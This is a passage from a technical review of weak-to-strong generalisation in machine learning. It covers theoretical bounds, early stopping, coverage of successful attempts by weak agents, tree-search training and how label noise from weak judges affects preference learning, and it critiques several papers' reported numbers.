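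Expansion is more useful as an explanation than as a routine check, because measuring it requires correct labels, to identify the wrongly labelled examples, and a way to generate neighbours. Finding the exact set with the least expansion is also too hard, so Lang and colleagues approximate it by retraining the classifier on many samples.

Somerstep and colleagues (2024) explain weak-to-strong generalisation as the transfer of a latent concept, a pattern that the strong model learned in pretraining and that the weak labels only have to identify. Suppose a model has learned to judge essays by the quality of their arguments and by their length. It is given weak labels for 20 essays on which the two patterns would give different labels, and 14 of the labels match argument quality while 6 match length. If the model treats the labels as a true pattern with 30% random errors, the odds in favour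 of argument quality are (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880 to 1. It can then judge new essays by their arguments without reproducing the errors in the weak labels.

This explanation requires the strong model to have the concept already, and the labels to fit that concept better than any other. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Somerstep and colleagues also found limits to fine-tuning on weak labels, and derives a limit that holds for any classifier trained this way. With errors and disagreement measured by KL divergence, the strong model's error is within C · √disagreement of the weak model's, where C is an unspecified constant. If C is 1, the weak model's error is 0.50 and the disagreement is 0.04, the strong model's error is between 0.30 and 0.70. If further training reduces the disagreement to 0.01, the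 range narrows to 0.40 to 0.60. Because training on weak labels minimises the disagreement, it gradually removes the strong model's room to improve on the weak one.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar limit for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. With two classes and a disagreement of 0.01, the strong model's average gap between confidence and accuracy can differ from the weak model's by at most 10 percentage points. A strong model that closely imitates an overconfident weak model therefore becomes overconfident too. In their experiments on judging which of two responses is less harmful, larger strong models tended to be worse calibrated, and calibration error first fell and then rose as the weak model grew. Measuring only accuracy may be misleading if later steps use the model's probabilities.

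### When the strong model can copy everything

A strong model that can represent the target can probably represent the weak model too. One objection is that, given enough weak labels, the strong model should learn to copy the weak one, and a more capable model should copy it better. The misfit inequality supports this objection. If the strong model can represent the weak model's function exactly, then that function is the closest fit to the weak labels, so the misfit is zero and the two models have equal errors.

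In the essay example, a third possible pattern is to predict exactly what the weak model would say. This pattern matches all 20 labels, so the labels are about 200,000 times as probable under it as under argument quality with 30% errors. If the strong model initially assigned imitation a millionth of the probability of argument quality, argument quality is still about 5 times as probable after those 20 labels. After 40 labels with the same error rate, imitation is about 40,000 times as probable. The objection is therefore correct in the limit of many labels, but training may stop well before then. Several theory papers from 2026 calculate what happens before that limit, using models simple enough to solve.

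*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies early stopping in networks with a fixed, random first layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. The weak network has limited width but is otherwise fitted perfectly to the correct answers. The strong network is infinitely wide and learns from the weak network's predictions. By time t it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each component of those predictions, where ψ is larger for components that are easier for it to learn.

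Suppose the task has ψ = 1 and the weak network's mistakes have ψ = 0.01. At t = 5, the strong network has learned 99% of the task and 5% of the mistakes. At t = 500, it has learned 99% of the mistakes too. If the values of ψ were swapped, stopping at t = 5 would leave the strong network with most of the mistakes and little of the task.

Oliveira and Paquette scale the target so that a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The strong network starts with this error and, if training never stops, ends with the weak network's error. Stopping earlier can give a much lower error, but never one below the square of the weak network's error. If the weak network's error is 0.1, for example, the strong network's is at least 0.01. For the simplest targets, stopping at the right time achieves an improvement of this order. The improvement can be smaller for targets that mix simple and complex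 components, because the components need different stopping times. The analysis relies on a Gaussian approximation that matches their simulations, but they have not proved that it holds for these networks.

Something similar happens in language models. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping training when true accuracy peaked raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop gave only about a third of that gain, so finding the best stopping point requires some correct labels.

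In the equal-capacity regressions of Zeinalpour and Najafi, a shortage of labels gives the same protection as early stopping. With m labels, the second model keeps only the part of the first model's solution that lies in m random directions. Once m reaches the number of parameters, it copies the first model exactly. In one simulation with 400 parameters, the second model was worse than the first below about 17 labels and better above that, with the advantage shrinking towards zero as the number of labels approached 400. With noisier data and a different distribution of inputs, it was better than the first with one or two labels, worse with 3 to about 29, and better again beyond that. The gain depends on the inputs varying more in some directions than in others. If they vary equally in all directions, a shortage of labels removes signal and error in the same proportion.

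Equal capacity therefore doesn't prevent improvement in that setting, but it does in their second one, where each model has its own random features and the weak model's errors come only from having too few. There the strong model needs more features than the weak one, and the effect of extra labels depends on whether labels or features are scarcer. For inputs with 400 dimensions, a weak model with 16 features and a strong one with 320, their formulas predict an improvement between about 45 and 143 labels, none between 143 and 649, and an improvement again above 649. In that last range, the strong model still has too few features to copy the weak one exactly, so more labels only reduce random error. With more than 400 features and more than 400 labels, it could represent the weak model exactly and would copy it perfectly.

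The source of the weak model's errors also matters. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse the noise left in the first model by stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model from one or a few examples at a time. They find that a second model can filter out this noise, even if it has the same capacity as the first.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strong model's error can fall faster than the weak model's as the data grow, but not if the weak model is optimally tuned. The faster fall is always achievable when the weak model is poorly tuned and its errors come mainly from random variation, provided that the strong model has a suitable size and penalty on large weights. Part of a measured gain may therefore come from making up for the weak model's poor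 tuning, and tuning that model properly first would show how much.

All of these theories assume fixed features, but fine-tuning a language model changes its features. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on weak labels and then trained a linear classifier on the new activations with correct labels. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for a classifier trained on the original activations. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model, which no theory with fixed features can explain. The theories still give a reason to tune the number of weak labels and the length of training, since more of either can make the result worse.

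### How the results varied with model size

If prior knowledge decides the outcome, larger pretrained models should gain more from the same weak labels. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the prediction held, and the PGR rose with the size of both the weak supervisor and the strong model. It was above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest strong models.

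On chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move in a position, the PGR instead fell as the strong model grew, for a given weak model. It could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest weak models. The large models did much better when trained on correct labels, so they could represent the behaviour, but training on the weak labels did not elicit it.

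Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. This improved the PGR on chess, especially for the largest models. In preliminary experiments, it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting which chat responses people prefer. These results are consistent with bootstrapping working by avoiding large gaps between models, because a larger gap reduced the PGR only in chess.

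Burns and colleagues suggest that the difference between tasks depends on salience, meaning how readily the strong model's internal representations express the task. Some evidence comes from few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. On seven language tasks, prompting with five correct examples worked poorly for most model sizes, but the largest models often did about as well as they did with fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples were often enough to show these models which task to do. When the five examples had weak labels, the largest models did about as well as, or better than, models fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way.

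The pretraining text probably contained similar tasks, which may have inflated these results. Burns and colleagues therefore also used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models whose pretraining had included no class labels. The strong models still clearly outperformed AlexNet. This suggests that a model can gain the ability from pretraining without having seen the task itself.

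The same experiments show why a low PGR is poor evidence that the strong model cannot represent a behaviour. With the smallest weak model and the largest strong one, the median PGR on language tasks was about 0.25. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels, and the PGR rose to nearly 0.8. The models and the weak labels were the same, so the strong model already had the knowledge when the PGR was low.

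### Testing a particular model

The most direct test is to train the strong model on a small set of correct labels, using the same trainable parameters and kind of loss as the planned run, and then score it on held-out examples. If it clearly beats the weak model, it can represent the better behaviour, and this kind of training can reach that behaviour, at least from correct labels. With 400 test questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so detecting a small advantage requires a larger test.

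Repeating the test with, say, 100, 200 and 400 labels gives a hint about whether the model already had the ability. If 100 labels bring most of the improvement, it probably did, because so few examples could hardly have taught it the task. If the score keeps rising with each doubling, the model may be learning the task from the labels, and errors in weak labels would then do more damage.

If training fails, the score on the training examples helps to identify the cause. If the model cannot fit even those examples, too few of its parameters may have been trained, or the learning rate may be wrong. Training more parameters or trying other learning rates would show which. If the model fits the training examples but does not improve on new ones, it has memorised them, and the more likely problem is too little data or too little prior knowledge. In both cases, some setting of the parameters might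 still work.

Few-shot prompting takes less compute because it requires no training. A good score shows that the model has the knowledge and that a few examples can bring it out. A poor score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since in the experiments of Burns and colleagues most model sizes did badly with five examples on tasks they could learn by fine-tuning. The wording of the prompt may also have lowered the score, so it is worth trying several wordings.

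Repeated sampling involves drawing many answers from the untrained strong model and checking whether any is correct, which can reveal abilities that a single answer would miss. If the model solves a task on 2% of attempts, 100 attempts will include at least one success 87% of the time. A success shows that the model can already produce the behaviour, so training only has to make it more frequent. If all 100 attempts fail, the model may still be able to produce the behaviour, because a success rate of up to about 3% is compatible with that result. The test also needs tasks that are hard to solve by luck, since ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time.

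Failing all three tests is harder to dismiss, particularly if the failure persists when the whole model trains on several thousand correct labels. In that case, there is no measured gap between the weak model and the ceiling for weak labels to recover. The simplest remedy may be to use a different strong model. Another is to train the same model further on unlabelled text related to the task. When Burns and colleagues did this for chat preferences, the PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 from only about 0.1, even when measured against a ceiling that had received the same extra training.

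## Checking that the weak model finds successful outcomes

A strong model that can represent the better behaviour may still never learn it if the weak model's attempts contain too few examples. Ye and colleagues require only that some positive share of all attempts succeed. That condition is too coarse for someone collecting data, because the weak model can succeed a hundred times on one task and never on another.

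### Counting successes task by task

Coverage at M attempts is the share of tasks on which at least one of M attempts succeeds. If the weak model succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^M. SFT on successful trajectories needs nothing more. A preference pair that contrasts a success with a failure needs one of each, and the chance that M attempts include both is

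1 − (1 − p)^M − p^M

With a success probability of p = 0.05, six attempts include both a success and a failure 26.5% of the time, and thirty attempts do 78.5% of the time. The figures are the same for p = 0.95, because failures are then as rare as successes are at p = 0.05. With p = 0.5, six attempts include both 97% of the time.

These figures hold for one task, and p usually varies widely between tasks. Suppose one weak model succeeds on 10% of attempts at every task, while another always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average a 10% success rate, but after 30 attempts per task, the first has solved 96% of the tasks and the second only 10%. The second has also produced no task with both a success and a failure. Because of this variation, *I-SDPO* (2026) averages the chance of total failure, (1 − p)^M, over tasks instead of computing it from the average p. Unequal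 success rates always raise that average, so coverage is lower than the average p suggests.

The gap can be large in practice. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests an agent in AlfWorld, the simulated household that Ye and colleagues also use. The agent succeeded on 11.5% of its attempts. If every task had that success rate, 64 attempts at each would have solved 99.96% of them, but they solved only 56.2%. The agent succeeded on 30% of attempts at tasks that involved picking up and placing one object, and on 0.15% when there were two objects.

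A model may be able to do a task even when all its sampled attempts fail. In the same study, training the agent with random rewards raised the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts to 87.2%. Before training, 63% of the agent's actions had failed, so invalid commands may explain some of the unsolved tasks. It helps to read a few failed attempts before concluding that a weak model cannot do a task.

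Extrapolating from a small number of attempts is also risky. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average chance across problems fell much more slowly, because many problems had tiny success rates.

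A pilot run should therefore record the number of successes on each task. If M attempts include c successes, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, would have included at least one is

1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task with 2 successes in 30 attempts, six attempts would have found a success 37% of the time. One pilot with 30 attempts per task thus gives the coverage for every smaller budget, but not for a larger one. Tasks without successes need particular care. At 95% confidence, six failures out of six are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, and thirty out of thirty with a rate of up to 9.5%.

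### From attempts to a trajectory tree

The method of Ye and colleagues still needs expert data, because the weak model first trains on expert trajectories. They vary the weak model's attempts at each task by changing the temperature and top-p, which control how random its choices are. An optional term in the loss pushes the model away from an earlier exploring version of itself, so that new attempts differ from old ones.

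A program merges the attempts at each task into a tree whose root is the task instruction. Every other node holds an observation and the agent's written thought and action. To add a step, the program looks for a child node with exactly the same action and a similar observation, meaning that the sentence embeddings of the two observations are close enough. If it finds one, it reuses that node and increases its visit count. Otherwise it starts a new branch. Because actions must match exactly, searches for "red running shoes" and "running shoes red" go into separate branches. The program stores the environment's score for each attempt at the attempt's last node.

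One of their two methods, Tree DPO, turns the branches into preference pairs. The other uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a technique known from programs that play board games. The search repeatedly walks from the root to the end of a branch. At each node it chooses the child with the highest value of

total reward / visits + γ · √(ln(all visits) / visits)

The first part is larger for children that have led to high scores, and the second is larger for children with few visits. Suppose γ is 1 and a node has two children. One has 8 visits and an average reward of 0.5, and the other has 2 visits and an average of 0.4. Their values are 1.04 and 1.47, so the search tries the second. After each walk, the search adds the final score to the totals of all nodes on the path. After the last walk, it goes down the tree once more, always taking the child with the highest average reward. The strong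 model then learns to imitate the resulting trajectory by SFT.

The search does not call the environment or the weak model. Attempts merge only while their actions are identical from the start, so every complete path has the same actions as some recorded attempt. The search can choose a good attempt but cannot construct a success that the weak model never had, although Ye and colleagues describe it as combining the best nodes. If every attempt at a task scores zero, the search returns one of the failures, and someone has to remove that task or the strong model will learn to imitate the failure.

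Ye and colleagues do not compare their method with the simplest alternative, imitating the highest-scoring attempt at each task, so it is unclear how much the search contributes. The two approaches can differ. For example, if one branch holds one perfect attempt and three failures, and another holds two attempts that each scored 0.5, the second branch has the higher average at first. The first can overtake it as the search keeps returning to the perfect attempt. The search takes little computing time. In WebShop, the simulated shop, building the tree took 0.41 seconds and 100 walks took 0.23 seconds.

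### What the agent experiments found

In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B is the weak model and Llama-2-13B is the strong one. Ye and colleagues compare their methods with the SFT baseline and two extensions of it. One, called ETO, trains the baseline further with DPO on pairs from its own exploration. The other runs the baseline eight times on each test task and keeps the attempt that the environment scores highest. To set the ceiling, they train the SFT baseline with DPO to prefer expert trajectories to its own. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

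| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model after SFT | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| SFT baseline | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| ETO, exploring for itself | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| SFT baseline, best of eight | 52.3 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| Tree DPO on weak attempts | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| MCTS on weak attempts | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

These scores give Tree DPO a PGR of 54% in WebShop, 90% in ScienceWorld and 79% in AlfWorld, and MCTS a PGR of 88%, 108% and 89%. Ye and colleagues write that their method recovers "up to 39.4%" of the ceiling model's performance, which does not follow from the table. They also give 4.3% as Tree DPO's largest improvement over the weak model, but the table shows gains of 6 to 14 points.

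The high PGRs overstate what the weak attempts contributed. The SFT baseline, which was trained without them, has PGRs of 35%, 79% and 47%. Tree DPO improved on that baseline by 2.2, 1.8 and 4.5 points, and MCTS by 5.9, 4.6 and 6.0.

The PGR can exceed 100%, as it does in ScienceWorld, because the ceiling is the score of one particular way of using expert data, and another method can beat it. That result depends on the number of attempts per task. MCTS scored 57.6 with five attempts and 58.2 with six, but 54.9 with seven, which is below the ceiling of 56.9. The table reports the best of these scores, so it probably overstates the method's performance a little.

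Ye and colleagues varied the number of attempts from three to ten, and in all three environments scores rose at first and later fell. In AlfWorld the fall began after seven attempts. Extra attempts cannot reduce coverage, but they may add misleading branches, or the differences may partly be noise. Five runs with different random seeds gave p-values of 0.0003 for Tree DPO and 0.0001 for MCTS against the SFT baseline, but these account only for variation between runs and not for the limited number of test tasks. AlfWorld has 134 unseen test tasks, so a single score near 57% has a margin of error of about 8 points, though comparisons between models on the same tasks are more precise.

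It is also unclear which model Ye and colleagues trained on the weak attempts. Their Tree DPO objective uses the weak model as the reference, but in the theoretical section they once name the SFT baseline instead and predict that uninformative pairs will leave the strong model at that baseline. Elsewhere, they describe the supervision as purely weak. If training started from the SFT baseline, the results show that weak attempts can add to expert data. The results support the much bigger claim that weak attempts can replace expert data for the strong model only if training started from the pretrained model. Anyone relying on the method should test it from the starting point they intend to use.

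A better weak model gave larger gains. With Llama3-8B as the strong model in WebShop, the SFT baseline scored 60.8. Using attempts by Llama2-7B raised this to 61.3 with Tree DPO and 63.7 with MCTS, while using attempts by Llama2-13B raised it to 62.0 and 65.3, respectively. A much larger strong model, Llama2-70B, also improved with MCTS, gaining 5.3 points in WebShop, 4.5 in ScienceWorld and 5.3 in AlfWorld.

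None of these experiments tests what happens when coverage is low. The weak model's success rate was 87% in WebShop and 55.5% in ScienceWorld, and it completed 44.8% of the tasks in AlfWorld. Its average reward in WebShop was only 47.1 despite the 87% success rate, so a success there cannot mean a perfect score. A stricter definition of success would give lower coverage from the same attempts, so a user should choose the definition before counting successes.

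### Weak models as sources of reasoning data

Mathematics problems make coverage easier to study, because a program can check the final answers. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared Gemma2-9B with Gemma2-27B, given the same computing budget for writing solutions. The smaller model needs about a third of the computation per token, so it can make three attempts for every one by the larger model. If the larger model solves a problem 30% of the time, the smaller one needs a success rate of just over 11% to have the same chance of finding a correct solution in three attempts.

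On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the 9B model's coverage was 11% higher than the 27B model's when it made three attempts per problem to the larger model's one, and 6% higher when it made thirty to the larger model's ten. Bansal and colleagues then trained the 27B model on each model's correct solutions. Training on the 9B model's solutions gave higher accuracy than training on the 27B model's own, by 5.8% in relative terms at the smaller budget and 4.3% at the larger one. When each model wrote only one solution per problem, the 9B model's data gave worse results, so its advantage came from making more attempts.

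Making more attempts per problem increases both coverage, the share of problems solved, and variety, the number of different correct solutions to each. To separate these effects, Bansal and colleagues made 30 attempts per problem with the smaller model but kept only one correct solution to each. Training on this set worked better than training on the successes from a single attempt per problem, but worse than training on all the correct solutions from the 30 attempts, so coverage and variety both helped. It is unclear how much the extra attempts raised coverage, because they report 43% coverage for 30 attempts in this experiment and 70.7% in another.

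The weaker model's advantage depends on being able to discard wrong solutions. Without correct answers to check against, these stayed in the training data and made up more than 65% of the solutions from each Gemma model. Training on the larger model's data then gave slightly better results. The cheaper of two Gemini models kept its advantage without filtering, but 5 solutions per problem worked better than 35 for two of the three models trained on them. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of bad solutions among the 35.

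Training on everything a weak model writes can leave the strong model worse than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used Gemma-2b to supervise Llama2-70b on MATH problems without access to the correct answers. After imitating all of Gemma-2b's solutions, most of which were presumably wrong, Llama2-70b scored 10.0%, compared with 11.6% for Gemma-2b.

Yang and colleagues obtained much better results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by keeping only the problems on which the weak model's answer matched the answer the strong model gave after seeing a few examples. The weak model scored 25.2%. The strong model scored 29.0% after training on all the weak model's solutions, and the best model trained on the filtered data scored 60.1%. But few problems pass the filter when the weak model is rarely right, and on MATH so little data remained that they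 added randomly chosen examples. Filtering also favours problems the weak model can already solve, so a filtered set may be accurate but contain few hard problems.

In those experiments, the weak model had learned from human solutions. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, instead used small models already trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's high-scoring attempts more likely. These models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Yuan and colleagues used SFT to train larger models to imitate these chains, with one attempt per problem.

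A 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 60.2% to 79.0% after it imitated only the reasoning chains with correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which itself scored 59.0%. Training the larger model directly with RL raised its score to 80.2%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 32.2%, imitating all chains lowered the larger model's score to 52.0%, while imitating only those with correct answers raised it to 69.2%. Compared with imitating all chains, filtering for correct answers improved the score by 17 points with the smaller teacher and 8 points with the larger one.

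A teacher's accuracy did not fully determine how well its student performed. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.2% on MATH after imitating all the chains of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, but only 67.2% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not gone through RL. The smaller teacher's solutions apparently showed a way of working through problems that the larger teacher's lacked. The smaller teacher had learned this through RL, so using such a teacher still requires exploration, but a smaller model does it.

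### What failed attempts can add

Yuan and colleagues also trained models only on chains that ended in a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 43.8%. Training on all chains gave 45.6%, and training on only the correct ones gave 50.8%. They write that the wrong chains did better than the full set, but their table shows the opposite. A chain with a wrong answer can still contain useful steps and show the model how to work through a problem at length. This benefit depends on the strong model being able to do the individual steps correctly. Imitating flawed chains can also do harm, as the drop to 52.0% with the weakest teacher shows.

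The weak model's wrong solutions are safer to use in comparisons, where they serve as rejected responses. After filtering, Yang and colleagues sampled several answers from the improved strong model and treated its most frequent answer as correct if it was frequent enough. When the weak model had given a different answer, they used its solution as the rejected response in a preference pair. With Gemma-2b as the weak model, DPO on all the pairs, including some in which the weak solution was the chosen response, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 64.5%. In a test with Llama2-7b as the weak model, pairs made only from the strong model's own answers lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, whereas pairs that included weak solutions raised it by 3.6. The weak model's mistakes apparently provided a contrast that the strong model's own samples lacked.

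The result only partly carried over to harder problems. On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points with all three weak models. ORPO, a related method for training on preference pairs, raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points on pairs built the same way.

Failed attempts can also be compared with each other if the scoring gives partial credit. *SpeechGym* (2026) describes training voice agents with groups of attempts at the same task. When only the final outcome counted, 84% of the groups gave no training signal, almost always because every attempt had failed. When each turn earned credit for correct tool calls, 99.6% of the groups gave a signal, because two failed attempts usually differed in how many calls they got right. WebShop and ScienceWorld also give partial credit, but AlfWorld scores each attempt as 0 or 1.

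In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained models to predict what happens after a robot's action. It kept failed attempts in the training data because they also show what followed each action. Models trained on attempts by an earlier version of the robot's policy, whose behavior was more varied, predicted better on both tasks than models trained on attempts by the final version. A policy can therefore become more reliable but a poorer source of exploration data.

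When the only score is success or failure, a model learns very little from a task if every attempt fails. GRPO, a widely used RL method, compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If all the scores are zero, they don't differ from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem, as *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) points out. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four RL methods, including two that estimate the value of intermediate steps, on a task the starting model never solved. All four still scored zero after training, even though two ran about five times as long as the others. All four did learn a version of the task that the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

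Ye and colleagues' experiments give weaker evidence for learning from failure than their paper's title suggests. Only Tree DPO trains the strong model on failed attempts, using them as the rejected halves of preference pairs. In the MCTS method, failures only affect which attempt the strong model imitates, and that method scored higher in every comparison. Ye and colleagues did not test either method with the failures removed.

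### When the strong model should explore for itself

If it is practical to have the strong model attempt the tasks, its attempts are the obvious alternative to the weak model's. Ye and colleagues' ETO baseline, which learned from the strong model's exploration, scored 0.5 to 2.3 points below Tree DPO. But ETO also forms its preference pairs without the tree, so the gap could come from the change of explorer, the way of making pairs, or both. Running the same search on the strong model's attempts would have separated the two effects.

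Their scores suggest one reason why a weaker explorer might help. The SFT baseline solved 51.5% of the AlfWorld tasks in one attempt and 55.2% in the best of eight. If every task had the same success rate and attempts were independent, eight attempts would have solved 99.7%. The baseline evidently got similar results each time it tried a task. It failed all eight attempts on about 45% of the tasks and succeeded on roughly 93% of its attempts at the others. Such a model produces both a success and a failure on few tasks. Another model may fail on different tasks, even if it solves fewer overall.

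A pilot can test whether the weak model solves tasks that the strong model misses by giving both models the same tasks and computing budget. Suppose the strong model solves 120 of 200 tasks and the weak model solves 90, including 20 that the strong model never solved. Adding the weak model's attempts would raise the number of tasks with at least one success from 120 to 140. If the weak model solved nothing that the strong model missed, the strong model should generate its own attempts, unless the weak model's are cheap enough to provide more usable successes for the same money.

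Hints can help with the tasks that neither model solves, even when more attempts may not. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates when it helps to give the model a hint on some of a fixed number of attempts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time without a hint and 20% with one, sixteen attempts without hints have a 15% chance of producing at least one success, while eight without hints followed by eight with hints have an 85% chance. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead starts the model partway through a known solution, which made many previously unsolved problems learnable. A weak model's successful trajectory could provide such a starting point, if the environment can replay its first steps.

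Even if the weak model's attempts cover the tasks well, they may still miss situations that the strong model will meet. In the web shop, the strong model might open a product page that no weak attempt reached, so the training data would contain no example of what to do next. This becomes more likely as tasks get longer. If the strong model has a 5% chance of leaving the recorded paths at each step, it will leave them in about 64% of 20-step trajectories. From there, it depends on its earlier knowledge and on how well the training generalises. Ye and colleagues tested on unseen tasks in AlfWorld and ScienceWorld, so the improvement did extend beyond the recorded attempts, but they did not measure how the model performed after leaving familiar paths.

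The theory of preference learning gives a similar reason to collect fresh attempts. DPO on a fixed dataset needs the broad coverage that Song and colleagues described. Methods that sample from the model during training need only local coverage, meaning coverage of policies close to the reference model (*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, 2026). *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports a simulation with 30 contexts and 10 actions, in which the fixed data covered the best permitted actions poorly. Methods limited to those data failed to find these actions, while versions that explored rarely tried actions and collected new preferences did better.

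In on-policy distillation, the strong model writes its own responses, and the weak model only supplies a training signal on them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL, then used the resulting change in its behaviour as the signal for training a 7-billion-parameter model. For the same number of training steps, this worked better than running RL on the larger model directly.

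The small model in such work is often weak only in size. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the teachers for mathematics and reasoning puzzles were better than the larger model before training, though worse than that model after its own RL. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the small expert scored 51.8% on graduate-level science questions, while the larger model scored 38.9% before training and 56.5% afterwards. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same expert reached 54.4%, but it lowered the larger model's score on an instruction-following test from 26.3% to 25.9%. The expert scored 26.0% on that test, so the larger model had little to learn from it there. The drop is small, but it is a reason to test the strong model on tasks outside the training data, even when that model generates its own attempts during training.

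## Deciding who scores the outcomes and how their errors spread

A weak model that finds successes is useful only if something can distinguish them from its failures. In many experiments described as weak supervision, a strong scorer separates them, so the results are poor evidence about a weak model's judgement.

### Four kinds of scorer

In the agent experiments of Ye and colleagues, each environment scores finished trajectories by its own success criteria, and the weak model does not score them. A program that checks final answers plays the same role for mathematics problems. Developers who use such a scorer assume that its criteria capture what they want and that no attempt can meet them by a trick. Ye and colleagues present their weak model as a stand-in for people who cannot reliably evaluate a more capable model, but those people would have no environment score. The experiments therefore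 show that a weak model can explore on behalf of a strong one, but not whether it could supervise one when nobody can check the outcome.

A strong judge is a model at least as capable as the one in training. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o scored responses to 271,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen response. Using a strong judge assumes that one exists and that its preferences match the developer's. Having GPT-4o rank responses from small models combines weak data with strong supervision, and a good result may come entirely from the ranking.

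An experiment tests weak judgement directly only when a weak model acts as the judge. This setup assumes that the judge is usually right and that its mistakes are hard for the stronger model to learn. Even then, the judge has usually been trained on reliable labels. Burns and colleagues trained their weak models on correct labels, and *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) trained its weak model on human preferences from the same dataset it later labelled. Neither experiment shows what a weak judge could do on a task with no reliable labels.

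Geng and colleagues always mark the larger model's response as chosen, so they need no judge to compare responses. Their rule assumes that larger models tend to give better responses on the prompts in question. People believe this because larger models score higher on benchmarks with correct answers, so the rule still depends on reliable scoring, done earlier and on whole models instead of single responses. Success with the rule doesn't show that a weak model can recognise a better answer.

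### Checking the model-size rule

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best set of pairs, which came from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. The same model averaged 57.2 before training, 63.4 after training on the size rule's labels, and 62.9 after training on GPT-4o's labels.

Although the averages are similar, the choice of scorer can matter for a particular skill. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, GPT-4o's labels led to a score of 62.4, compared with 57.7 for the size rule. On the MATH problems, the size rule did better, 42.6 to 40.6.

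The 80.5% is also not the share of correct labels, because GPT-4o makes mistakes too. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that its predecessor, GPT-4, agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Their result is still useful, but it shows only that replacing about a fifth of the labels with a strong judge's verdicts did not raise the average score.

The agreement rate applies only to this pair of models and these prompts. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 14.1 and the smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 25.3, so on similar prompts the size rule would often mark the worse response as chosen. The models' scores on the task are a better guide than their parameter counts. If a trusted judge labeled 400 pairs, those labels would give an estimate of the rule's agreement rate to within about 4 percentage points.

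### What random errors cost

Suppose a scorer gets a share e of the pairs wrong, and chance alone decides which ones. The simplest preference loss is linear and equals the rejected response's reward minus the chosen one's. Every pair then pushes the model with the same strength towards the response marked chosen. Wrong labels push in the opposite direction from correct ones, so the average push is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times what it would be if every label were correct. With e = 0.2, the average push is 60% as strong.

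The direction stays right as long as e is below one half, and more data can make up for the weaker signal. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a signal 0.6 times as strong needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many pairs to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

DPO uses a logistic loss, which reacts differently. Let m be the margin, the implicit reward of the truly better response minus that of the worse one. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the loss is

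(1 − e) · [−ln σ(m)] + e · [−ln σ(−m)]

Without errors, a larger margin always lowers this loss, so there is no best finite value. With errors, the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − e, which gives

m = ln((1 − e)/e)

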